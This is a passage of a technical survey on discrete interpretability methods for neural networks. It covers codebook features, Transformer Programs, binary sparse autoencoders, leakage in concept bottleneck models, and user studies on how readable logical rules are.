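Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, start with a trained transformer and restrict what its layers can pass on. They give each attention head or MLP a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors called codes. For every token, the program compares the output a with each code c by cosine similarity:

a · c / (|a| |c|)

It then replaces the vector a with the sum of the k most similar codes. Each code is therefore either on or off, and with k = 1 the method resembles assigning an input to its nearest prototype. The straight-through estimator lets the gradient pass through the choice of codes, and an extra loss term keeps the chosen codes close to the vectors they replace.

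The first test used an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. A four-layer transformer read the state numbers digit by digit and learned to continue the sequence:

| Where the codebooks are | Codes per token (k) | Valid moves in generated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
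| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the network in the third row. Some of its codes stood for individual states, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing these codes with those of another state shifted the network's predictions to that state's successors, so the network does use them. But this network had lost about a third of its ability to make valid moves.

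The drop in accuracy was smaller on real text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks scored 46.8%, so adding the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by 60%. With 64 codes per head, the larger model scored 48.4%. In a 21-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, eight codes per head reduced accuracy from 59.3% to 57.9%.

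Tamkin and colleagues checked what the codes meant by switching them on while the model was writing. Switching on codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. The researchers did not write rules over the codes.

### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) make almost all of a transformer discrete so that a program can convert it into Python code. They divide each token's vector into separate slots. Most slots hold a variable that takes one of a fixed set of values, and some hold whole-number counts. An attention head reads one variable from the current token, uses a learned table to select the value to match in other tokens, and copies a variable from the nearest match into a new slot. Some heads count the matches instead. Each MLP is a lookup table that maps a few variables to one.

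Training uses Gumbel-Softmax with a falling temperature to learn which variables each part reads and what its table contains. Argmax then fixes every choice. Only the final classifier keeps continuous weights, which it adds up to score the possible answers.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a sequence, with inputs of at most 16 tokens and networks of one to three layers. Five of the programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. The least accurate program, whose task was to list symbols in order of frequency, got 75.7% right. On a more realistic task, finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a two-layer program reached an F1 score of 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for a standard transformer.

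However, standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and their lead exceeded 50 percentage points with the longest inputs and largest vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks where training found none.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that the scores for single tokens can hide serious failures. They trained 2,160 of these networks and compared the share of correct tokens with the share of completely correct answers. These are the results for the best network on four of the nine tasks:

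| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Better training examples and a larger network raised the share of entirely correct addition answers to 76.3%, but rounding could still greatly reduce accuracy. At one point in a training run, the soft network solved 90.5% of additions, while the program extracted from it solved 14.2%. By the end of the run, when the temperature had fallen, the network solved 56.1%.

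A discrete program makes errors easier to find and explain. One program, trained to count how often each number occurs in a list, was right on every test example, but a logic solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted the seven 4s correctly but output six, because no training example had required the answer seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with higher counts and retrained five networks. All five then gave correct answers for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

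### Later ways of extracting programs

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) discretise only the network's connections. Random sampling with a falling temperature selects which numbers each MLP unit reads and which token each attention head copies from, but the numbers themselves stay continuous. After training, a program tests whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value", then searches for a short formula that reproduces each MLP unit.

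For a task that requires the exclusive OR of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to x + y − 2xy. LogicCBM uses the same formula, but here it is exact because the inputs are always 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues checked the programs on test data. The programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but scored 67% on division by three and 2% on a physics task. The benchmark also left out tasks whose rules the formula search can't express.

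Both of these designs require a specially built transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary trained transformers. It rewrites each one in RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, then intervenes on parts of the program to find a small part that is sufficient. This often produced simple programs when the network was small and also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

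### Yes-or-no features

Most research on the concepts inside large language models uses sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' active features vary in strength, and a feature's meaning can change with its strength. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that responds to documentation inside Python code when strongly active, but to many unrelated kinds of text when weakly active.

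One way to make features discrete is to set every active feature to 1. In tests on two small language models, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, training kept the k strongest features, rounded them and used a straight-through estimator based on an S-shaped function. Gumbel-Softmax was also tested, but it made training unstable until the features were divided into k groups and one was picked from each.

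The language models predicted text less accurately when binary features replaced continuous ones. To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had another language model write a description of each feature and then use that description to predict where the feature would be active. In the smaller model, binary features scored at least as well as continuous ones on an unweighted average. When frequently active features were given more weight, the binary ones often scored worse.

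Some binary features had become active very often. In one layer, the most common was active on over half of all tokens, whereas no continuous feature exceeded 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these features. Binary features kept their advantage in the larger model even after weighting (0.80 against 0.66), but that result comes from a single training run. The researchers don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

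Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their autoencoder sets each feature to 1 if its score is at least 0 and also uses an S-shaped function for the gradient. To discourage features that are active everywhere, they add an entropy penalty on how often each feature is active across a batch of examples and another penalty on features that tend to occur together.

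In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, this method found 3,882 features with at least some interpretable meaning, while the best continuous method found 2,540. Its average interpretability score was lower (0.36 against 0.44), and its error in rebuilding the vectors was slightly higher. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower score to complex features that are hard to put into words.

To measure how much information a yes-or-no feature leaves out, they also gave each feature four bits, which allow 16 possible strengths. This reduced the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. The drop in active features fits their suggestion that a binary autoencoder splits a graded property, such as a colour, into several yes-or-no features.

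### Rules over features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They left the attention features continuous during training and discretised them only to write and test rules. In a typical rule, a Canadian city earlier in the text AND "speaks" as the current word activate a feature that promotes the word "English". Joining such rules with OR gives a DNF formula.

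The method extracts these rules from the network's weights, as TELL does. For each output feature, it finds 100 input features that promote the output feature and, for each of those inputs, 100 features that direct attention to it. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, although the rules were less accurate in later layers.

Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict whether each feature was on or off. The "on" examples were the 100 texts in which the feature was most active, and the "off" examples were texts in which its activation was zero. The test therefore doesn't show how well the rules handle weak activations, which are the hardest to classify as on or off.

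Even in the first layer, over a quarter of the features also depended on something being absent. One feature responds to the end of web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" appears in the text. Adding words of this kind to texts lowered the features' activation, which confirms the words' effect. A literal such as "NOT twitter" would exaggerate this effect, because the word weakens the feature's response without necessarily switching it off. Another feature tends to become more active the more often "games" appears, which a 0 or 1 for the word's presence can't express.

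*GateWatch* (2026) uses rules over features to monitor language models while they run. The usual tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors. *GateWatch* instead thresholds the features of an existing sparse autoencoder and combines them in a small logical circuit. The circuit can be converted from a trained probe, found by direct search, or trained with gradients in a similar way to logic gate networks.

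Across 24 tasks, five-gate circuits came within 1.2 percentage points of probes that used every feature, beat those probes on ten tasks, and needed 4,380 times less memory. This is good evidence that short rules can classify what a model is processing. But the circuits are new classifiers built on the model's features, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model follows the same rules.

### Unstable names and enormous tables

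With a sparse autoencoder, a person or another language model has to name each feature from examples of when it is active, and the name may not fit. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary feature described as the verb "search" and its variants. It had a perfect interpretability score, yet it stayed off for several occurrences of such words. The score did not reflect this because its negative examples were random texts, which rarely contain words about searching.

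The features may also change when researchers train the autoencoder again. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few extremely large values dominate the internal vectors. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. The large values lie mostly along one direction, and each run had rebuilt that direction from different features. When they handled it separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred, up from between 4% and 39.5%.

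*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens can reproduce much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but that the same features recur reliably only with more data. An autoencoder can therefore perform well before its features are stable enough to use in rules.

Even if the features were stable and well named, a full truth table would be too large to write out. Cho and colleagues' autoencoder for Llama 3.2-1B has 8,192 binary features, which allow 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, rows for a single token. If exactly 32 features were active at a time, there would still be about 6 × 10⁸⁹ rows. The number grows further with each additional token.

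Exact checks become impractical even for very small networks. When Lee and colleagues used a logic solver to verify a Transformer Program, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of eight. They could still run the program on every eight-token input, but only because the task had six symbols. Rules about a few features are much easier to check. For example, a circuit of five two-input gates can depend on at most six features, so its truth table has at most 64 rows.

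## Judging the effect on accuracy

Hard concepts usually make a network less accurate. In Vemuri and colleagues' comparison on bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model lost nearly 12 percentage points when its concepts were made hard. However, soft scores can raise accuracy by carrying information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. If a hard model loses only the accuracy that came from this unrelated information, the drop corrects an inflated result and should not be counted as a drawback of readable rules.

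### What rounding removes

Some of the information that rounding removes is about the concept itself. A score of 0.55 for "bone spur" indicates more doubt than a score of 0.95, and a label predictor may need that information when an x-ray is unclear. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built an artificial dataset to which such doubt is central. In one of its two classes, the points came from overlapping groups, so nobody could tell whether the concept was present. Doubt about the concept was therefore the best evidence for that class. The model reached 99.7% accuracy with soft scores but only 51.9% with hard values, which is close to chance.

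Rounding can also remove information that doesn't belong in the score. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two soft models on pictures of simple coloured shapes. Both predicted practically every concept and label correctly, but one was trained with a tenth of the weight on concepts in its loss. When the true 0s and 1s replaced the predicted scores, the model with the larger concept weight stayed at 100% accuracy and the other fell to about 33%. The second model's scores were already on the correct side of 0.5, so rounding them would have had the same effect, a discretisation gap of about 67 points. Its label predictor had learned to use differences between scores that round to the same value.

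### Measuring leakage

As described earlier, Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage by how far the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label once the hard values are known. With y for the label, s for the soft scores and b for the hard values, their formula is

I(y; s | b) = H(y | b) − H(y | s, b)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. Suppose 100 x-rays all have a narrowed joint space, and 50 of them are severe. The hard value leaves one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. Now suppose 50 of the x-rays score above 0.8 for narrowing, and 40 of those are severe, compared with 10 of the other 50. Knowing which half an x-ray is in reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the soft scores leak 0.28 bits.

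Parisini and colleagues use a different measure, the concepts-task leakage score. It compares each predicted concept sᵢ with the true value cᵢ of the same concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(sᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

I(sᵢ; y) is the information the predicted concept gives about the label. The score is positive if the prediction is more informative about the label than the concept itself. Across eight dataset settings, models with higher scores tended to lose more accuracy when true concept values replaced the predicted ones. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.84.

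The same experiments suggest some causes of leakage. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts that the task required, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was too simple for the task. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage in soft models but never eliminated it.

### Labels from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much information about the label can leak through irrelevant concepts. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always 0. A label predictor should then do no better than guessing, but with soft scores it was right 69% of the time.

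The concept predictor had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so it can't have learned to encode them in its scores. The explanation is that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies even among images that are clearly not a 4. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

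Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test and got 67% accuracy with soft scores and 51% with hard values. They also ran it without removing any digits, again with only two digits as concepts. Those two digits make up about a fifth of the images, and guessing gets half of the rest right, so a model using only the concepts would score about 60%. The hard model scored 59.6% and the soft model 64.2%.

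Leakage can be much greater when the label error also trains the concept predictor. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, they determine the label, and otherwise the model has to guess, so the concepts support 75% accuracy. Unless the concepts had a large weight in training, the soft models exceeded 90% by encoding the third number in the scores for the other two.

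### CBM-Bench

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft models on photographs, training six models three times each with the same type of image network. The hard ones were an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one at a time using its earlier predictions, and two versions of a stochastic model, which learns how concepts vary together and draws them jointly. The soft ones were the standard concept bottleneck model, a version by Almudévar and colleagues that discourages irrelevant information, and the concept embedding model, which passes a whole vector for each concept to the label predictor.

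The datasets were CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs, and two collections with labelled parts of animals and objects:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Hard models | Soft models | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Hard-concept models have low accuracy on PartImageNet because the concepts don't distinguish the classes well. Many of the 158 classes share the same parts, such as "quadruped head" and "car side mirror". An oracle, meaning a classifier that receives the true 0s and 1s, reaches only about 12% accuracy, and the hard models come within three points of that. The soft models beat the oracle by about 60 points, a lead that can't come from the named concepts as annotated.

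There is no oracle figure for Pascal-Part, so the cause of the gap is less clear. The two stochastic models differ by 18 points, although both are hard. One estimates the links between concepts separately for each image, while the other uses the same links for all images. Much of the loss may therefore come from the design and training of particular models. Alshami and colleagues also mention that hard models are difficult to optimise.

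Hard concepts barely reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, unlike in Vemuri and colleagues' comparison. One possible reason is that the hard models in *CBM-Bench* average their predictions over 100 random draws of the concepts, which preserves some of the uncertainty that a single threshold would discard.

Concept accuracy is little help in judging this effect. On PartImageNet it was 98% or 99% for all six models, but the average training image contains only about three of the 40 parts, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right 92% of the time. On the bird photographs, the model with the highest label accuracy, 74%, had by far the lowest concept accuracy, 72%.

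### Purity and intervention risk

Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage using Parisini and colleagues' score. The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, and the soft models had more, especially on the two datasets of parts.

A second measure, purity, is a true concept's agreement with its best-matching predicted concept minus its agreement with the second-best, averaged over the true concepts. The agreement between two concepts is 1/(1 + V), where V is the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known. Hard models had higher purity on all three datasets.

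Both measures favour hard models to some extent by design. Every CUB photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the species fully determines each true concept. A predicted concept that is also 0 or 1 can hardly contain more information about the species than the true concept does, so its leakage score has to be near zero. Purity penalises any variation in a score that the true label doesn't explain, and soft scores vary more. The results confirm that hard concepts restrict the information a single concept can carry, but they are weaker evidence about how much 112 concepts can carry together.

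The third measure combines these two with a test of where in the image the network finds its evidence:

intervention risk = leakage + (1 − localisation) + (1 − purity)

An intervention is a person's correction to a predicted concept. Localisation is the share of the network's evidence for a concept that lies inside the correct region of the image. Soft models tended to have higher accuracy and higher risk than hard models.

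The formula weights its three parts equally, which Alshami and colleagues describe as a heuristic, and it doesn't measure the effect of people correcting concepts. Localisation also depends heavily on the method used to find the evidence. For the standard soft model on birds, it was 28% with one method and 65% with another. Hard concepts did not clearly improve localisation. With the first method, the hard models scored between 34% and 38% on birds, and the soft models between 26% and 40%.

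### Whether hard concepts end leakage

Parisini and colleagues write that hard models have no leakage "by definition". By "hard" they mean that the concepts are 0 or 1 and that the concept predictor and the label predictor learn separately, each from true values. The label error therefore never reaches the concept predictor, and the label predictor cannot learn the quirks of predicted scores. The formula of Ragkousis and Parbhoo similarly gives zero leakage if the label predictor receives only b, because it then has no additional s to learn from.

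Mahinpei and colleagues disagree. They defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two at random and recording which side each image fell on. They then used these concepts to predict whether a digit was odd or even, this time with only 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
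| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Hard values carried less information than soft scores, but predictions from 100 of them were still 28 points more accurate than guessing. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* as evidence that hard models leak information through irrelevant concepts.

The two sides are partly using different definitions of leakage. The true value of a random concept contains information about the digit, so a measure that compares predicted concepts with true ones finds no leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues object that a person would never regard these concepts as reasons for the answer. Both points are valid, but the objection matters more for rule extraction, because a rule over 100 meaningless concepts could have perfect fidelity and explain nothing.

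The definition of Parisini and colleagues also excludes many of the hard models in this field. When a network learns its concepts through the straight-through estimator, errors in the label change the concept predictor. The predictor's outputs are 0s and 1s, but training can still push them towards a code for the label. Eight concepts are enough for such a code, since eight binary values have 256 combinations and there are 200 bird species.

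### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The most detailed evidence comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). The original dataset records which attributes one annotator saw in each photograph. Most concept models use species-wide labels, which Koh and colleagues made by majority vote, so a label can give the colour of a bird's legs even when a branch hides them.

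The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of the pairs of photographs and concepts. A predictor that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. Standard models score about 95%, which they can achieve only by predicting attributes typical of the species but not recorded by the annotator.

The researchers trained several classifiers to predict the species from the true attribute labels for each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. A model could do better than this, because a single annotator makes mistakes and a photograph contains finer evidence than a yes or a no. But 37.5% is far below the 70% or more usually reported for concept models.

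The researchers then restricted how much of a photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained networks on the species labels for concepts alone, without using the species itself, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the finished scores. The photographs were 224 pixels wide and high:

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy, soft scores | Species accuracy, rounded scores |
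|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

Species accuracy fell from 72% to 43% when each score could use only a small patch, so much of the information about the species had come from outside the patch that should show the attribute. Some of the drop may have other causes. A small patch can miss a shape or pattern that a person would use, and the smaller patches were used with a different type of network.

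Rounding made little difference in any row. Although the concept labels were already hard and the scores were rounded again before the final classifier, the rounded concepts identified the species about as well as the soft scores did. Limiting the evidence for each concept removed far more information about the species here than rounding did.

By contrast, training on the species as well raised species accuracy with rounded scores from 46.0% to 55.3% for 33-pixel patches, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training on the species labels had made the concepts better at identifying species but worse at representing the features they are named after.

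The nearest-code test, which assigns each photograph to the species with the closest concept code, shows the same thing without a trained classifier. It identified 70.5% of the birds correctly for a concept embedding model and 45% for the model with 33-pixel patches. In effect, the concept embedding model's rounded concepts act as a species label with some errors.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on what "has a striped wing" means. If it means that the species typically has striped wings, the code encodes what it should. If it means that a striped wing is visible in the photograph, the network is often inferring the attribute from the species, so a rule that predicts the species from the attribute is circular.

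Even with small patches, a model can predict a concept from the wrong part of the bird. When the 33-pixel model learned from the species labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts was near the correct part 80% of the time, but for body concepts only 18% of the time. The model often predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is a good clue to the species. When it learned from labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

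### When the extra information is useful

Leakage can be desirable. The audit cites Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 argument that a model missing important concepts may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided that the leakage stays in a known place. Someone who only wants the best prediction has little reason to discard a signal that works on new data.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. A soft model could encode information about the spread in its score for aggressiveness. This might improve its recommendations, but a doctor who corrected the score would unknowingly erase that information.

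The best solution is usually to add the missing concept. If that isn't possible, some researchers give the label predictor unnamed extra inputs, hoping these will capture the missing information. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with three numbers, an extra input did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the scores for the named concepts still leaked information. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a model may rely on such inputs so heavily that it bypasses the concepts.

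Some of the information in a soft score is about the concept itself, as in the dataset with overlapping groups. A designer can often keep this information readable by splitting the concept into finer ones or adding "unclear" as a third value next to "present" and "absent".

### Keeping doubt and limiting leakage

Lockhart and colleagues preserve the concept predictor's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the predictor, rounds the resulting scores to 0 or 1, repeats this many times and averages the results. A value of 0.6 means that 60% of the runs found the concept. The method raised accuracy on the overlapping groups from 51.9% to 95.2%, while accuracy on the irrelevant-digit test stayed at 50.2%. When they averaged the scores without rounding them first, accuracy on the irrelevant digits rose to 64.9%, which shows that leakage had returned.

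The hard models in *CBM-Bench* work similarly. They draw 100 hard concept vectors for each photograph, so a concept with probability 0.63 is present in about 63 of them. The autoregressive model trains its label predictor in a separate stage. The stochastic model trains everything together, using binary straight-through Gumbel-Softmax to get gradients, with the temperature falling from 1 to 0.5.

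An extracted rule can be correct for every draw and still disagree with the model's final output when that output is an average over draws. Suppose the rule is "severe = spur AND narrowed" and each sign has an independent probability of 0.6 on a given x-ray. Rounding gives 1 for both, so a person applying the rule would answer "severe". But both signs are present in only 36% of the draws, so the averaged answer is "not severe". A fidelity test should therefore compare the rule with the averaged output if that is what the model uses.

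Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage only where the hard concepts are insufficient. They first train a decision tree on hard concepts. Where that tree can't separate the classes any further, a second tree may split the examples using the soft scores of the concepts already used on that path. In the earlier example, the rule "narrowed" could become "narrowed AND narrowing score above 0.8", and the reduction in uncertainty, 0.28 bits, would estimate the leakage. A reader can then see which rules depend on soft scores.

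Sun and colleagues go further and remove the trained label predictor. In their model, SupCBM, a fixed table records which concepts belong to which class, and each class's score is the sum of its concepts' scores. Two classes with the same concepts always get the same score, so the model can't use hidden signals to tell them apart. But class information can still enter the concept predictor during training. Each image gets labels only for concepts that belong to its correct class, and the label error also adjusts the concept predictor, so learning the concepts is close to learning the class.

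### Comparing soft, hard and oracle accuracy

A simple test can show how much of an accuracy loss is a correction. It requires true concept labels and three measurements on the same test data:

1. Train a label predictor on the true hard concepts. Its accuracy is the oracle accuracy.
2. Train the same kind of label predictor on the predicted soft scores.
3. Train it again on the rounded scores.

For the first step, Parisini and colleagues recommend trying a linear predictor and then more flexible ones. If only the flexible ones do well, the concepts are sufficient but the linear predictor is too simple. If none do well, concepts are missing. They also suggest training a network without concepts to see what accuracy is possible from the images.

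Suppose the soft model scores 85%, the hard model 78% and the oracle 80%. Rounding costs seven points, which divide as follows:

soft − hard = (soft − oracle) + (oracle − hard) = 5 + 2

About five points come from information that the true 0s and 1s don't contain, and about two are a loss that better concept predictions might recover. The split is approximate because the soft model also makes mistakes about concepts, and its extra information may include legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present or the degree to which it is.

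Published results show three different patterns. The figures for birds come from linear classifiers fitted to the scores of a standard soft model, before and after rounding. Those for PartImageNet come from separately trained models:

| Data | Soft | Hard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 71% | 9–10% | about 12% |
| Birds, labels for each photograph | 57% | 52% | 37.5% |
| Birds, labels for each species | 69% | 68% | 100% |

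On PartImageNet, nearly all of the drop in accuracy corrects a figure that was too high. With labels for each photograph, the bird concepts give an accuracy about 15 points above the oracle's, even after rounding. They probably carry information about the species beyond the annotated attributes, although errors in the annotations may account for some of the difference.

The test can't detect leakage when all images of a species share the same concept labels. Those labels identify the species, so Parisini and colleagues' oracle scored 100%, which no model can exceed. A designer who has only species-level labels needs either labels for individual images or a check of whether each concept score depends on the part of the image that its name refers to.

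## Judging whether people can read and use the rules

Rounding concepts usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but it is supposed to produce rules that people can read. *Logic Explained Networks* presents such rules as clear and compact. But researchers often judge readability by whether a result makes sense to them, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Others measure properties of the rules instead of testing readers.

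### Counting clauses, literals and concepts

The usual measures are the number of clauses, literals per clause and different concepts. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025), for example, compares the number and length of its rules with the branch count and depth of decision trees.

The number of clauses in a rule doesn't show how many a reader has to check, because one matching clause is enough for a "yes" but every clause must fail for a "no". The rule (A AND B) OR (C AND D) OR (E AND F) has three clauses and six literals. The corresponding rule for "no" has eight clauses of three literals, because at least one concept in each pair must be absent. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, 2025) studies rules that limit this problem because both "yes" and "no" can be written with clauses no longer than some fixed length. Decision trees have this property, with their depth as the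 limit.

Counting literals treats "spur" and "NOT spur" as equally easy to read, and an average can hide one very long clause. Counting concepts ignores whether the reader knows what each concept means. A rule for malignant skin lesions consisting of the single word "telangiectasia" would get the best possible score on all three measures, but most people wouldn't know what to look for.

### Length, new terms and negation

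Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed answers from 367, having excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions. Participants read handwritten rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each line linked conditions, such as rainy weather and a grumpy alien, to types of food or drug. Participants had to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one condition would affect a recommendation's correctness.

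The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more food or drug type per line | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining new concepts separately, not within the lines | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Increasing the number of lines from two to ten added only eight or nine seconds, while increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 24. Participants were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the lines spelled it out. Defining "joint damage" as "spur OR narrowed" and using the new term throughout could shorten an arthritis rule, but these results suggest that readers would take longer to apply the rule.

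None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Questions about a changed condition were the hardest, and participants answered them less accurately than questions about what to recommend. The experiment varied the length of each line's output but not the number of conditions, so it doesn't directly test the effect of the number of literals per clause.

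*Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) compared DNF with CNF and several nested forms of logic. The 25 participants, recruited at MIT, each answered 60 questions about highway driving, medical triage or a hand game. A typical question showed a traffic situation and a rule in plain English, and asked whether the car would speed up. Participants answered 92.6% correctly and took 32.5 seconds per question on average.

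DNF had no detectable advantage in accuracy, time or confidence, although a study this small could miss modest differences. Larger formulas took longer to read but did not measurably reduce accuracy. What the rules were about affected all three measures. Most participants found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic or having to keep track of left and right. The effort of checking each condition can therefore matter more than the form of the rule.

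The pilot study supports simplifying rules before showing them to people. Booth and colleagues had planned to include a form in which every clause mentions every concept, as in a rule taken straight from a truth table, but dropped it because pilot participants were unwilling to work through such long formulas.

Participants also had trouble with phrases that negate a whole group of conditions, such as "none of" and "not all of". These phrases slightly reduced accuracy, and 23 of the 25 participants said "none of" was hard. DNF avoids them because it negates only single concepts, so "NOT spur AND NOT narrowed" may be easier to read than "none of: spur, narrowed", even though it repeats the negation.

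### Tables and point scores

A formula may not be the best way to present a rule. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked 51 non-experts to evaluate credit applications using different formats. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which resemble simplified truth tables, than with trees or rules, and they also preferred the tables. Two other studies found trees easier than rules. Booth and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they measured different things and tested people with different levels of expertise.

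Part of the advantage of tables may come from their layout. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) tested 338 people on 18 rules about eight features. One group read the rules as ordinary text, and the others saw each feature in its own column. People who saw columns were 18 or 19 seconds faster on questions about what the rules predict, and 7 to 11 seconds faster on questions about what cases with the same prediction have in common. Accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points.

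The rules came from diabetes data, so pilot participants could answer from general knowledge without paying much attention to the rules. The researchers therefore replaced the medical features with minerals and invented a disease. A test of concept rules could have the same problem, because a birdwatcher might answer correctly without reading a rule about birds.

Rules such as "at least ten of these 20 concepts" are very long in DNF but easy to express as a sum with a cut-off. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* (2022) found that people generally worked faster with weighted sums than with DNF. People less familiar with logic also considered the sums easier to understand.

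However, a format that seems easier can lead to worse decisions. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model either as a DNF rule or as a score function, which adds up points. People relied more on the model and made more costly errors when they saw the score function. With fractional points, which made the score function look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the DNF rule.

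### Applying a rule, predicting the network and noticing errors

A person might use a rule to classify a new case, to predict what the network will do, or to notice that the network is wrong. The experiments on length and format mostly tested the first use, and suggest that people can apply short rules reliably if they know the facts. Lage and colleagues listed the facts of each case, but someone applying a bird rule first has to decide whether the bird in the photograph has a striped wing, and may disagree with the network about it.

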